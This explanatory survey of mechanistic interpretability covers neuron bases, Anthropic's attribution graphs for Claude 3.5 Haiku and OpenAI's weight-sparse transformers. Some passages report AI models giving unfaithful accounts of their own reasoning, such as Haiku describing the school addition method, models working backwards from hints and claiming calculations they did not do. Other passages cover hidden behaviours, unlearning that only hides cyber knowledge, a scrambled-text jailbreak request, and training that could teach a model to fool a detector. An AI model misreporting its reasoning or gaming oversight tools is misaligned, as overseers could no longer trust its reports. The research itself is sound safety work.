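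Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to focus on strong activations. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts", which divides the neurons in each layer into groups and uses only a few groups for each word. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

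They also tested whether descriptions of neurons were accurate. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers gave to another model. That model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95 percent accuracy. It also used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word, and these simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and parts of words.

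The 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from almost any random passage, but not from passages about the Lusitania. In the simulation, a harder test, the descriptions left out more than a quarter of what mattered. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

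The results could also depend on the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see the same tests run on gibberish, on attempts to make a model break its rules, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. People want explanations mainly for such unusual cases, and a description that holds for ordinary text may fail on them.

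### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) looks instead at what neurons contribute to the output. The researchers worked with Anthropic and used openly available models.

Researchers read a neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens, which Elie's *J-space, open models* explains. They slightly change the running total at one layer, record how the numbers in the last layer change, and average the results over many texts. The model's own table for scoring words then shows which words the change makes more likely.

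One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B becomes active both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. It does this only when its activation is negative, because its gate is closed otherwise. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

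Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can respond to very different texts, as the "John" neuron does, without contributing two unrelated concepts at once.

The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers don't need a new way to interpret neurons in every layer. Each fact was spread over many neurons, which generally represented related concepts. The researchers usually had to change many of these neurons before a model got the fact wrong.

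In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. An AI agent or a simple search program picked neurons that seemed relevant to a kind of harmful text, using the passages that activated them, their descriptions and the J-lens. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can learn how much weight to give each of thousands of clues, while a person or program that picks neurons by their names has to guess which ones matter.

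The neurons did better at changing a model's behaviour. Adding their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

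Strong interventions can be misleading, however. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in the seventh layer pushed up, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." But the first push at each neuron was 1.25 times the typical size of the whole running total at that layer. The reply therefore shows the effect of adding a very large amount of one output vector, which may have little to do with what the neuron normally does.

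### How many neurons one word takes

Even if every neuron were readable, researchers would still have to combine them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs for each word or part of a word, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss as Goodfire.

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families the group compared this way, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

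The group also rechecked Goodfire's model, this time counting a set of neurons that is active for every word and that Goodfire had left out. Goodfire's method then kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. A more efficient way of choosing which neurons to keep brought this down to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons looked selective partly because the model had sorted the words before sending them to different experts. The group has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model.

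These results don't contradict the claim that most poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they show how much is left to explain. 286,000 neurons can form about 41 billion pairs. If even 2 percent of the neurons were unreadable, more than 5,000 parts would be unexplained for every word.

### Labelled parts and an explained whole

One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the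 inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

Potts made his criticism before Goodfire published its technical paper. That paper and Anthropic's studies have since provided some evidence for the claim about individual neurons, but they do much less to answer Potts's other point or Hilton's. Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

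Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right because they are percentages of different things. Cammarata counts the parts that have a recognisable job, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's workings people can explain. Nobody has an agreed way to measure that, so his figure is a judgement, but it fits ARC's demanding standard, under which even the 432-parameter network is still unexplained.

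Correctly labeling a network's neurons can leave much of what the network does unexplained. In the modular-addition network, someone could label most of the neurons with the frequency of the waves they follow and still not know that the network adds, or why the waves all peak at the right answer. Similarly, someone could know that every transistor in the 6502 chip is a switch and still not know how the chip runs a program.

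Labels also leave out quantities. Suppose ten neurons each raise the score for "John" by 0.3, and two neurons each raise the score for "Luke" by 1.6. The totals are 3.0 and 3.2, so the model answers "Luke", even though five times as many neurons raise the score for "John". Even perfect labels would suggest the wrong answer. To predict the right one, we need to know how active each neuron is. That depends on earlier neurons and on attention heads, and the figures in this debate leave out attention heads.

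The list of names is growing quickly. Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up the parts of AI models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in November 2026 that it covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Such a catalogue helps most with the second of the six requirements for a full explanation, describing the parts and how they fit together, but it covers only the parts themselves. The connections between parts differ from one prompt to the next, so researchers have started by tracing them for a single answer.

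## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing how a model reached one answer

In March 2025 Anthropic published two studies of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the previous October, arrives at particular answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to tasks ranging from arithmetic to poetry. For each prompt the researchers produced an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to the answer and how strongly each one influenced the others.

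### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers began by training a second network, with 30 million features, to do the work of Haiku's neurons. This network receives the same input as a layer of neurons and is trained to produce the same output, so it can take the neurons' place in the calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only copies a layer's activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalizes the network for using many features at once, and on average only about 235 are active for each word or part of a word.

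The substitute makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer, they measure the gap between its output and the real neurons' output, and add the gap back as an error term that nobody can interpret. They also keep Haiku's attention heads, and fix how much each head draws on each earlier word at the values recorded from Haiku. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

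Next, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from features for Texas, 1.0 from features for naming a capital and 0.3 from error terms. The Texas features then supply 48 percent of its total input of 2.5.

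Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program removes the features that have little effect on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers explore them in an interactive viewer, label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles.

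The finished graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers test it by changing activations in Haiku itself. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and turned on features for California, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

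### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. In the graph, separate paths work out the rough size of the sum and its last digit:

| | Each number | The pair | The sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | about 30; about 59 | about 36 plus about 60 | about 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6; ends in 9 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | ends in 5 |

A third path has a precision between these two. Together, the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. In general, if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, only one answer fits. The model doesn't need to carry, because the estimate already covers the tens.

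The middle column is necessary because neurons and features add up their inputs. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every pair of numbers that sums to 5. It would add a contribution from each number and become active if the total passed a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both right pairs pass the threshold, at least one wrong pair must pass it too.

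A feature can detect one pair of digits, however. If "first number ends in 6" and "second number ends in 9" each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are true. Features for sums that end in 5 can then take input from the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs "lookup table" features, because they work like the addition table that children memorise.

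To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in Haiku. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as if Haiku had added the remaining 9 to itself. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" should then have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The tests support the claim that Haiku handles size and last digit separately, but the graph is not precise enough to predict every wrong answer.

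The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and similar periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. Another text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995, which Haiku predicted. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence of what the feature does than more tests on written sums would be, because the citation contains no explicit addition.

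The researchers at first mislabelled this feature. From the texts that activated it, they thought it stood for sums ending in 5. They found the mistake by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. Ameisen and colleagues point out that nobody can chart less orderly behaviour, such as refusing a request, as completely, and they suspect their labels there are much rougher.

Haiku's method may be related to the "clock" procedure of the small modular-addition network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that other language models place numbers on several circles, including one that repeats every 10 numbers and one that repeats every 100. A number's position on the first circle gives its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found show high- and low-precision versions of the same method, though features such as "the sum starts with 95" do not fit the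 circle description.

### The model's own account of its method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku had described the method taught in school rather than the one in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Haiku learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until the right digits became likely. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the calculation. The reply gives a valid way to add 36 and 59, which a reader could use to check the answer, but it doesn't accurately describe what happened inside the model.

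The steps a model writes out can be just as unreliable when they come before the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model wrote out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and features for the square root of 64 were active inside it. For a problem that required the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number to produce its intermediate steps.

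A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), examines which parts of a model's processing the model can put into words. Using the J-lens, the researchers concluded that models can report and reason with a small set of concepts, but cannot report a much larger volume of their processing. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

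In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the J-lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Models can apparently represent some facts about their own progress in a form they could report. If the features that add 36 and 59 belong to the larger part that models cannot report, Haiku could not have described them however the researchers had phrased the question. That would explain why Haiku described the school method instead, but researchers would need to test this on the sum itself.

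### A rhyme prepared before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku produces one word at a time, so it could have written most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looked for a rhyming word only at the end. The researchers expected to find this.

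Instead, the graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the first word of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features after "His hunger was", Haiku continued with "a powerful habit".

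The researchers then had Haiku write the second line 500 times under each of several conditions:

| Change at the line break | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, all others about 1% or less |
| Suppress both and add "green" | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% |

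These results are strong evidence that the features at the line break help determine the ending. In a related test, adding "green" had an effect only at the line break. The interventions set the suppressed features to minus ten times their normal activation, and a change that large could disrupt a model in unpredictable ways. But general disruption would not explain why Haiku still wrote sensible lines that ended in the added word.

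The table also shows that Haiku's choice of "rabbit" was not fixed in advance. Without any intervention, only 22 percent of the lines ended with "rabbit". Two candidates were active at the line break, and the words Haiku happened to produce before the end of the line could still lead to either. About a third of the lines ended with the word "it" whether or not the researchers suppressed both candidates, so Haiku must have had another way to find a rhyme.

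It is less clear how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not have planned the others, or the substitute may have missed the relevant features; the researchers could not tell which. They also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 percent of cases. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and Haiku ended the second with "verdant green", which does not rhyme. This shows that such features can steer many poems, but not that Haiku was already using them in those poems.

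### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the substitute is a poor copy. Ameisen and colleagues also built a substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model, which provides the best measurement of this. Without the corrections for each prompt, that substitute predicted the same next word as the original model in 50 percent of cases. The test left out the easiest words, because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. The normalised error in reproducing the neurons' output was 21.7 percent for Haiku's substitute, compared with 11.5 percent for the smaller model's.

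In a graph, these failures appear as error terms, which affect later features but have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace them back further. In one typical graph for the small model, 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt. Graphs for some prompts leave much more unexplained. When the researchers used scrambled spelling and capital letters to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, it refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find out how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful.

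The graphs also leave out why the attention heads attend to particular words. Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it chose B. The graph traces this to the letter B in the list of options, which does not explain how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct answer. Similarly, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". Researchers had explained this behaviour years before, with the circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method does worse here than the older ones.

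A graph also leaves out inactive features unless someone adds them by hand, even though an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when a person asks it a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and Haiku answers "Basketball". For the invented name Michael Batkin, they stay active, and Haiku declines to name a sport. The researchers needed to identify the suppressed features to explain the answer about Jordan, and they found them by comparing the two prompts.

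The substitute may also get the order of events wrong. On a puzzle that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's partner blank, a version with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. In the version that Anthropic used, a feature can act directly on every later layer, so the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model passes the information along step by step, the graph shows a direct path that the model doesn't use. The corrected substitute predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew with each further layer.

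Arora and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features, which could help researchers avoid some of these problems. Ameisen and colleagues had built a substitute for the model because features did much better than neurons on their tests of how readable and complete the graphs were. If neurons can do as well, researchers can trace the model's own parts without copying errors, though they would still have to explain attention.

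The work is also slow. Experienced researchers could sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture after one to two hours, but testing it took longer. In its summary, Anthropic put the total at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Researchers must also train the substitute first. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end AI chip. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of several open models, which spares other researchers some of this effort.

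### One answer and the whole model

The account of how the 6502 adds 6 and 7 also covers every other pair of one-byte numbers, because the wiring of the adder never changes. An attribution graph covers much less, because its attention values and error terms are specific to one prompt. From the graph for 36 + 59, we can identify some of Haiku's parts, see how they led to 95, and predict roughly what happens if someone changes one. We can't learn from it which sums Haiku gets wrong, or whether it adds longer numbers in the same way.

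Even translating a prompt changes the graph. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found 27 shared features that did not depend on the language. Of these, 20 were active in all three cases, but only 10 were important enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning. The researchers also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A feature labeled "say 'during'" in one graph therefore has a narrower function than its label suggests, and other features help produce the word in other prompts.

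Drawing more graphs would not solve this by itself. At one to two hours each, graphs for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would take one person five to ten years of full-time work, and sums are a tiny part of what people ask a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists completeness, scale and generality among the open problems of interpretability research, and warns that the gap between what models can do and what people can explain may widen as models grow.

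Ameisen and colleagues would prefer a single map of connections that holds for every prompt. They already have part of one, because many of the weights between the substitute's features are fixed. They made this partial map readable for two-digit addition by including only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections then made sense, which gave them a general account of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

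The researchers had much less success outside arithmetic. For a feature in the small model that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features unrelated to games. Millions of features add to the same running total, so almost any two have some connection, even if they are never active on the same text. The researchers tried giving more weight to pairs that are often active together, which removed many of the meaningless connections. But if one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so this also removes connections that matter.

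## A language model trained to have few connections

Ameisen and colleagues had to pick out the meaningful connections in their map of Haiku after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid tangled connections by training language models in which almost every weight is zero. A zero weight has the same effect as a missing connection.

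These models were small and learned only from Python code. After each training step, a program kept the largest values in each layer's tables of weights and set the rest to zero. At first it kept every weight, then it kept fewer and fewer over about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Neurons in an ordinary network have thousands of connections each, but OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports a few dozen per neuron in these models.

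The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an automatic pruning procedure searched for the fewest parts of the model that could still do the task, with every other part fixed at its average activation. The remaining parts had to give the right answer a typical probability of about 86 percent.

### Closing a quotation

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 parts and 9 connections.

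At the opening mark, one number in the model's running total indicates a double mark and another indicates a single one. Two neurons in the first layer combine these numbers. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other classifies it. In simplified form, their activations are:

| | Double mark | Single mark | Any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier | 1 | −1 | 0 |

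A later attention head carries the classifier's result to the end of the text. An attention head multiplies a number from the current position, called the query, by a number from each earlier position, called the key. The larger the product, the more the head copies a third number, called the value, from that position. In this circuit the query is constant, the detector supplies the keys and the classifier supplies the values.

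Suppose the query is 6 and there are 20 other words. The products are 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each other word. The head raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each product, which gives about 403 for the mark and 1 for each other word. The mark gets 403/423, or 95 percent, of the attention. The head outputs 0.95 after a double mark and −0.95 after a single one. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative output does the same for a closing single mark.

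This circuit does the task almost perfectly when the rest of the model is fixed at its averages, so its parts are sufficient. To test whether such circuits are also necessary, the researchers removed only the circuit's parts and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance. They also tested the assumption that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This did about 18 percent as much harm as removing the head's output, so the assumption is a good but imperfect simplification.

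The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could inspect all 41, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Jonas and Kording's methods could not provide that kind of understanding of the 6502.

The circuits had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference follows from how the models are built, because nearly every pair of neighbouring parts in an ordinary model has a nonzero weight between them. Still, anyone explaining the ordinary model would have to account for those extra connections.

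### Predicting the model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above a cut-off of 0.15, and one when it is below. Two opening brackets among 10 words and symbols average 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. One bracket among 10 averages 0.1, so it closes one. If the nested list grows to 40 words and symbols, the two brackets average only 0.05, and we would expect the model to close only one by mistake. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake, where the model closes two brackets when only one is needed.

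The researchers tried both tricks, and both worked. This is better evidence for their explanation than the small size of the circuit, because they predicted the mistakes from the explanation and then saw them in the complete model. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average too.

The researchers studied only three circuits this closely. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit is much harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers left another 59 parts out of their simplified account, and those have 1,217. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable contains text or a set of items.

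Circuits for more important behaviour would be larger still. In a comment on leogao's post announcing the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

### Small circuits that mislead

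A small circuit that does a task may not be what the model uses to do it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had reported. But the pruning procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a man's name should be followed by "is" and a woman's by "when". That circuit had about 30 parts and was over 95 percent accurate, while the circuit for choosing the correct pronoun had about 10 parts.

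Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The complete model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

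A reader of Drori's post offered an explanation. A pruning procedure has so many parts to choose from that it can delete a set whose effects cancel out in just the way the task requires. Pruning searches for a circuit that is accurate and small, but a circuit can be both without matching the model.

Drori mostly fixed deleted parts at zero, whereas OpenAI fixed them at their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but Drori then needed about 100 parts for the pronoun task. The criticism concerns pruning and does not show that sparse models are harder to understand than they seem. It weakens the sixteenfold comparison, which depends on pruning throughout, more than the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes in the complete model.

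Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. They tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 percent.

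By this test, most of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model remain unexplained. About 15 percent passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. The true figures may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words. For one weight in the quotation circuit, no rule about the current word alone worked, but a rule that could refer to words up to eight back did. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

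### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. OpenAI could not scale this approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable, and Barez and colleagues still listed this limit as an obstacle in November 2026.

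The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. Modern AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. One widely used chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, so skipping scattered zeros gives up most of its speed. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it, and they do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

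They therefore tried to explain an ordinary, existing four-layer model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every stage. Training rewarded accurate predictions of code when the calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

The researchers then gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the number that records the type of mark to its value for a single mark, and used a bridge to translate the change into the ordinary model. That model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The tests suggest that the two models represent these facts in related ways, but they don't show that the ordinary model follows the same steps.

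### Cheaper designs

Researchers have since looked for more efficient ways to make models readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each layer of their small story-writing model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each word. Another model, given descriptions of these neurons, was 87 percent accurate at judging which passages would activate them. Its accuracy was 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and guessing would give 50 percent. However, the ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons.

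The same researchers trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of the sparse layers in compressed form, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Lack of room can therefore produce mixed neurons, as the superposition hypothesis claims, but this result doesn't show how much mixing occurs in commercial models.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Before each layer of neurons, the model must express its activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations of an already trained model in a similar way, but here the neurons receive only the chosen features, so the model definitely uses them. A fixed formula generates the features, so they don't have to be stored in memory. Training took 8 to 14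 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability.

A design from the company Guide Labs is much more efficient. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labelled over a trillion words and parts of words with more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B to predict text through them. The score for each word is an exact sum of contributions, so anyone can see how much a concept added and turn it up or down. On standard tests, the model came within about 10 percent of the average for similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Madsen and colleagues found that the penalty for adding the concepts stayed small as models grew.

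However, the part that handles the concepts contains only 4 percent of the parameters and comes after all the ordinary layers. Examining it shows how concepts lead to a word, but not how the model determines which concepts apply. Unnamed concepts also contribute to each prediction.

People can also remove connections from a model after its main training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes removing all but about 0.4 percent of the attention connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters, without making their predictions worse. Circuits in these models then had up to 100 times fewer connections. This simplifies how information moves between words, but leaves the neurons as they were.

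These efficiency losses aren't directly comparable, because each design makes a different part of the model readable. OpenAI's design has the largest loss and is the only one meant to make every connection simple enough to follow. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models designed to be interpretable typically still do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks.

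### Scoring a search on readability

Training produced the detector and the classifier in the quotation circuit without anyone designing them, just as Thompson's evolutionary search produced his puzzling circuit. People can still explain the detector and the classifier, so a tool produced by a search can be understandable. Ordinary training scores only a model's output, but when OpenAI also restricted the connections, some of the resulting parts were ones people could understand.

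However, the number of connections in a model does not measure how well people understand it. A stricter limit could lead a model to develop parts that look simple but aren't, much as Drori's pruning produced neat circuits that misrepresented the model. The risk is greater when people train a model directly on the results of interpretability tools.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using such tools to choose what a model learns from each example. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang learns both, and Goodfire wants to keep only the arithmetic. Blocking the features for slang isn't enough, because the model learns to represent slang another way. Goodfire reports more success in reducing false statements. It rewarded a model using a detector that read the activations of a fixed copy of the model, so the model had less opportunity to learn to fool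 the detector. The detector still worked on the trained model.

If a tool helped shape a model, a good result from that tool is weaker evidence that people understand the model. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and keeping a different set for testing.

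## What levels an explanation of a whole language model would need

The circuit that closes quotation marks explains one habit of one small model. A commercial language model has an enormous number of habits, and people can ask several kinds of question about each. For example, if a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with a verb, it should choose "are" rather than "is", because the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". People might ask why "are" is right, what steps the model takes to reach it, which parts of the model carry out those steps, or how training led the model to do it this way.

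He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose sorting such questions by Marr's three levels: what a machine computes and why, by what procedure, and in what physical form. They count "these neurons record whether the subject is plural" as a claim about physical form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for the multiplications and the chips that carry them out. Claims about what neurons record and claims about multiplications and chips answer different questions, so it helps to give each its own level. Marr's levels also leave out how a machine came to be the way it is, and adding a level for this, which for a neural network is its training, makes five.

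### Five kinds of question

Only the task determines whether an answer is a mistake. Some people do write "the keys to the cabinet is", so a model whose job is to predict what people write should sometimes predict "is". In an assistant whose job is to write correct English, the same word is an error, even if the model computes it in the same way. Developers know the training goals because they wrote them, but they can't infer much from "predict the next word" about what a model ends up doing. He et al. (2024) thought that researchers had neglected the level of the task in favour of circuits. They used deception as an example. Before researchers can look for the neurons behind a model's lies, they have to define what counts as a lie for a model and find out when it lies.

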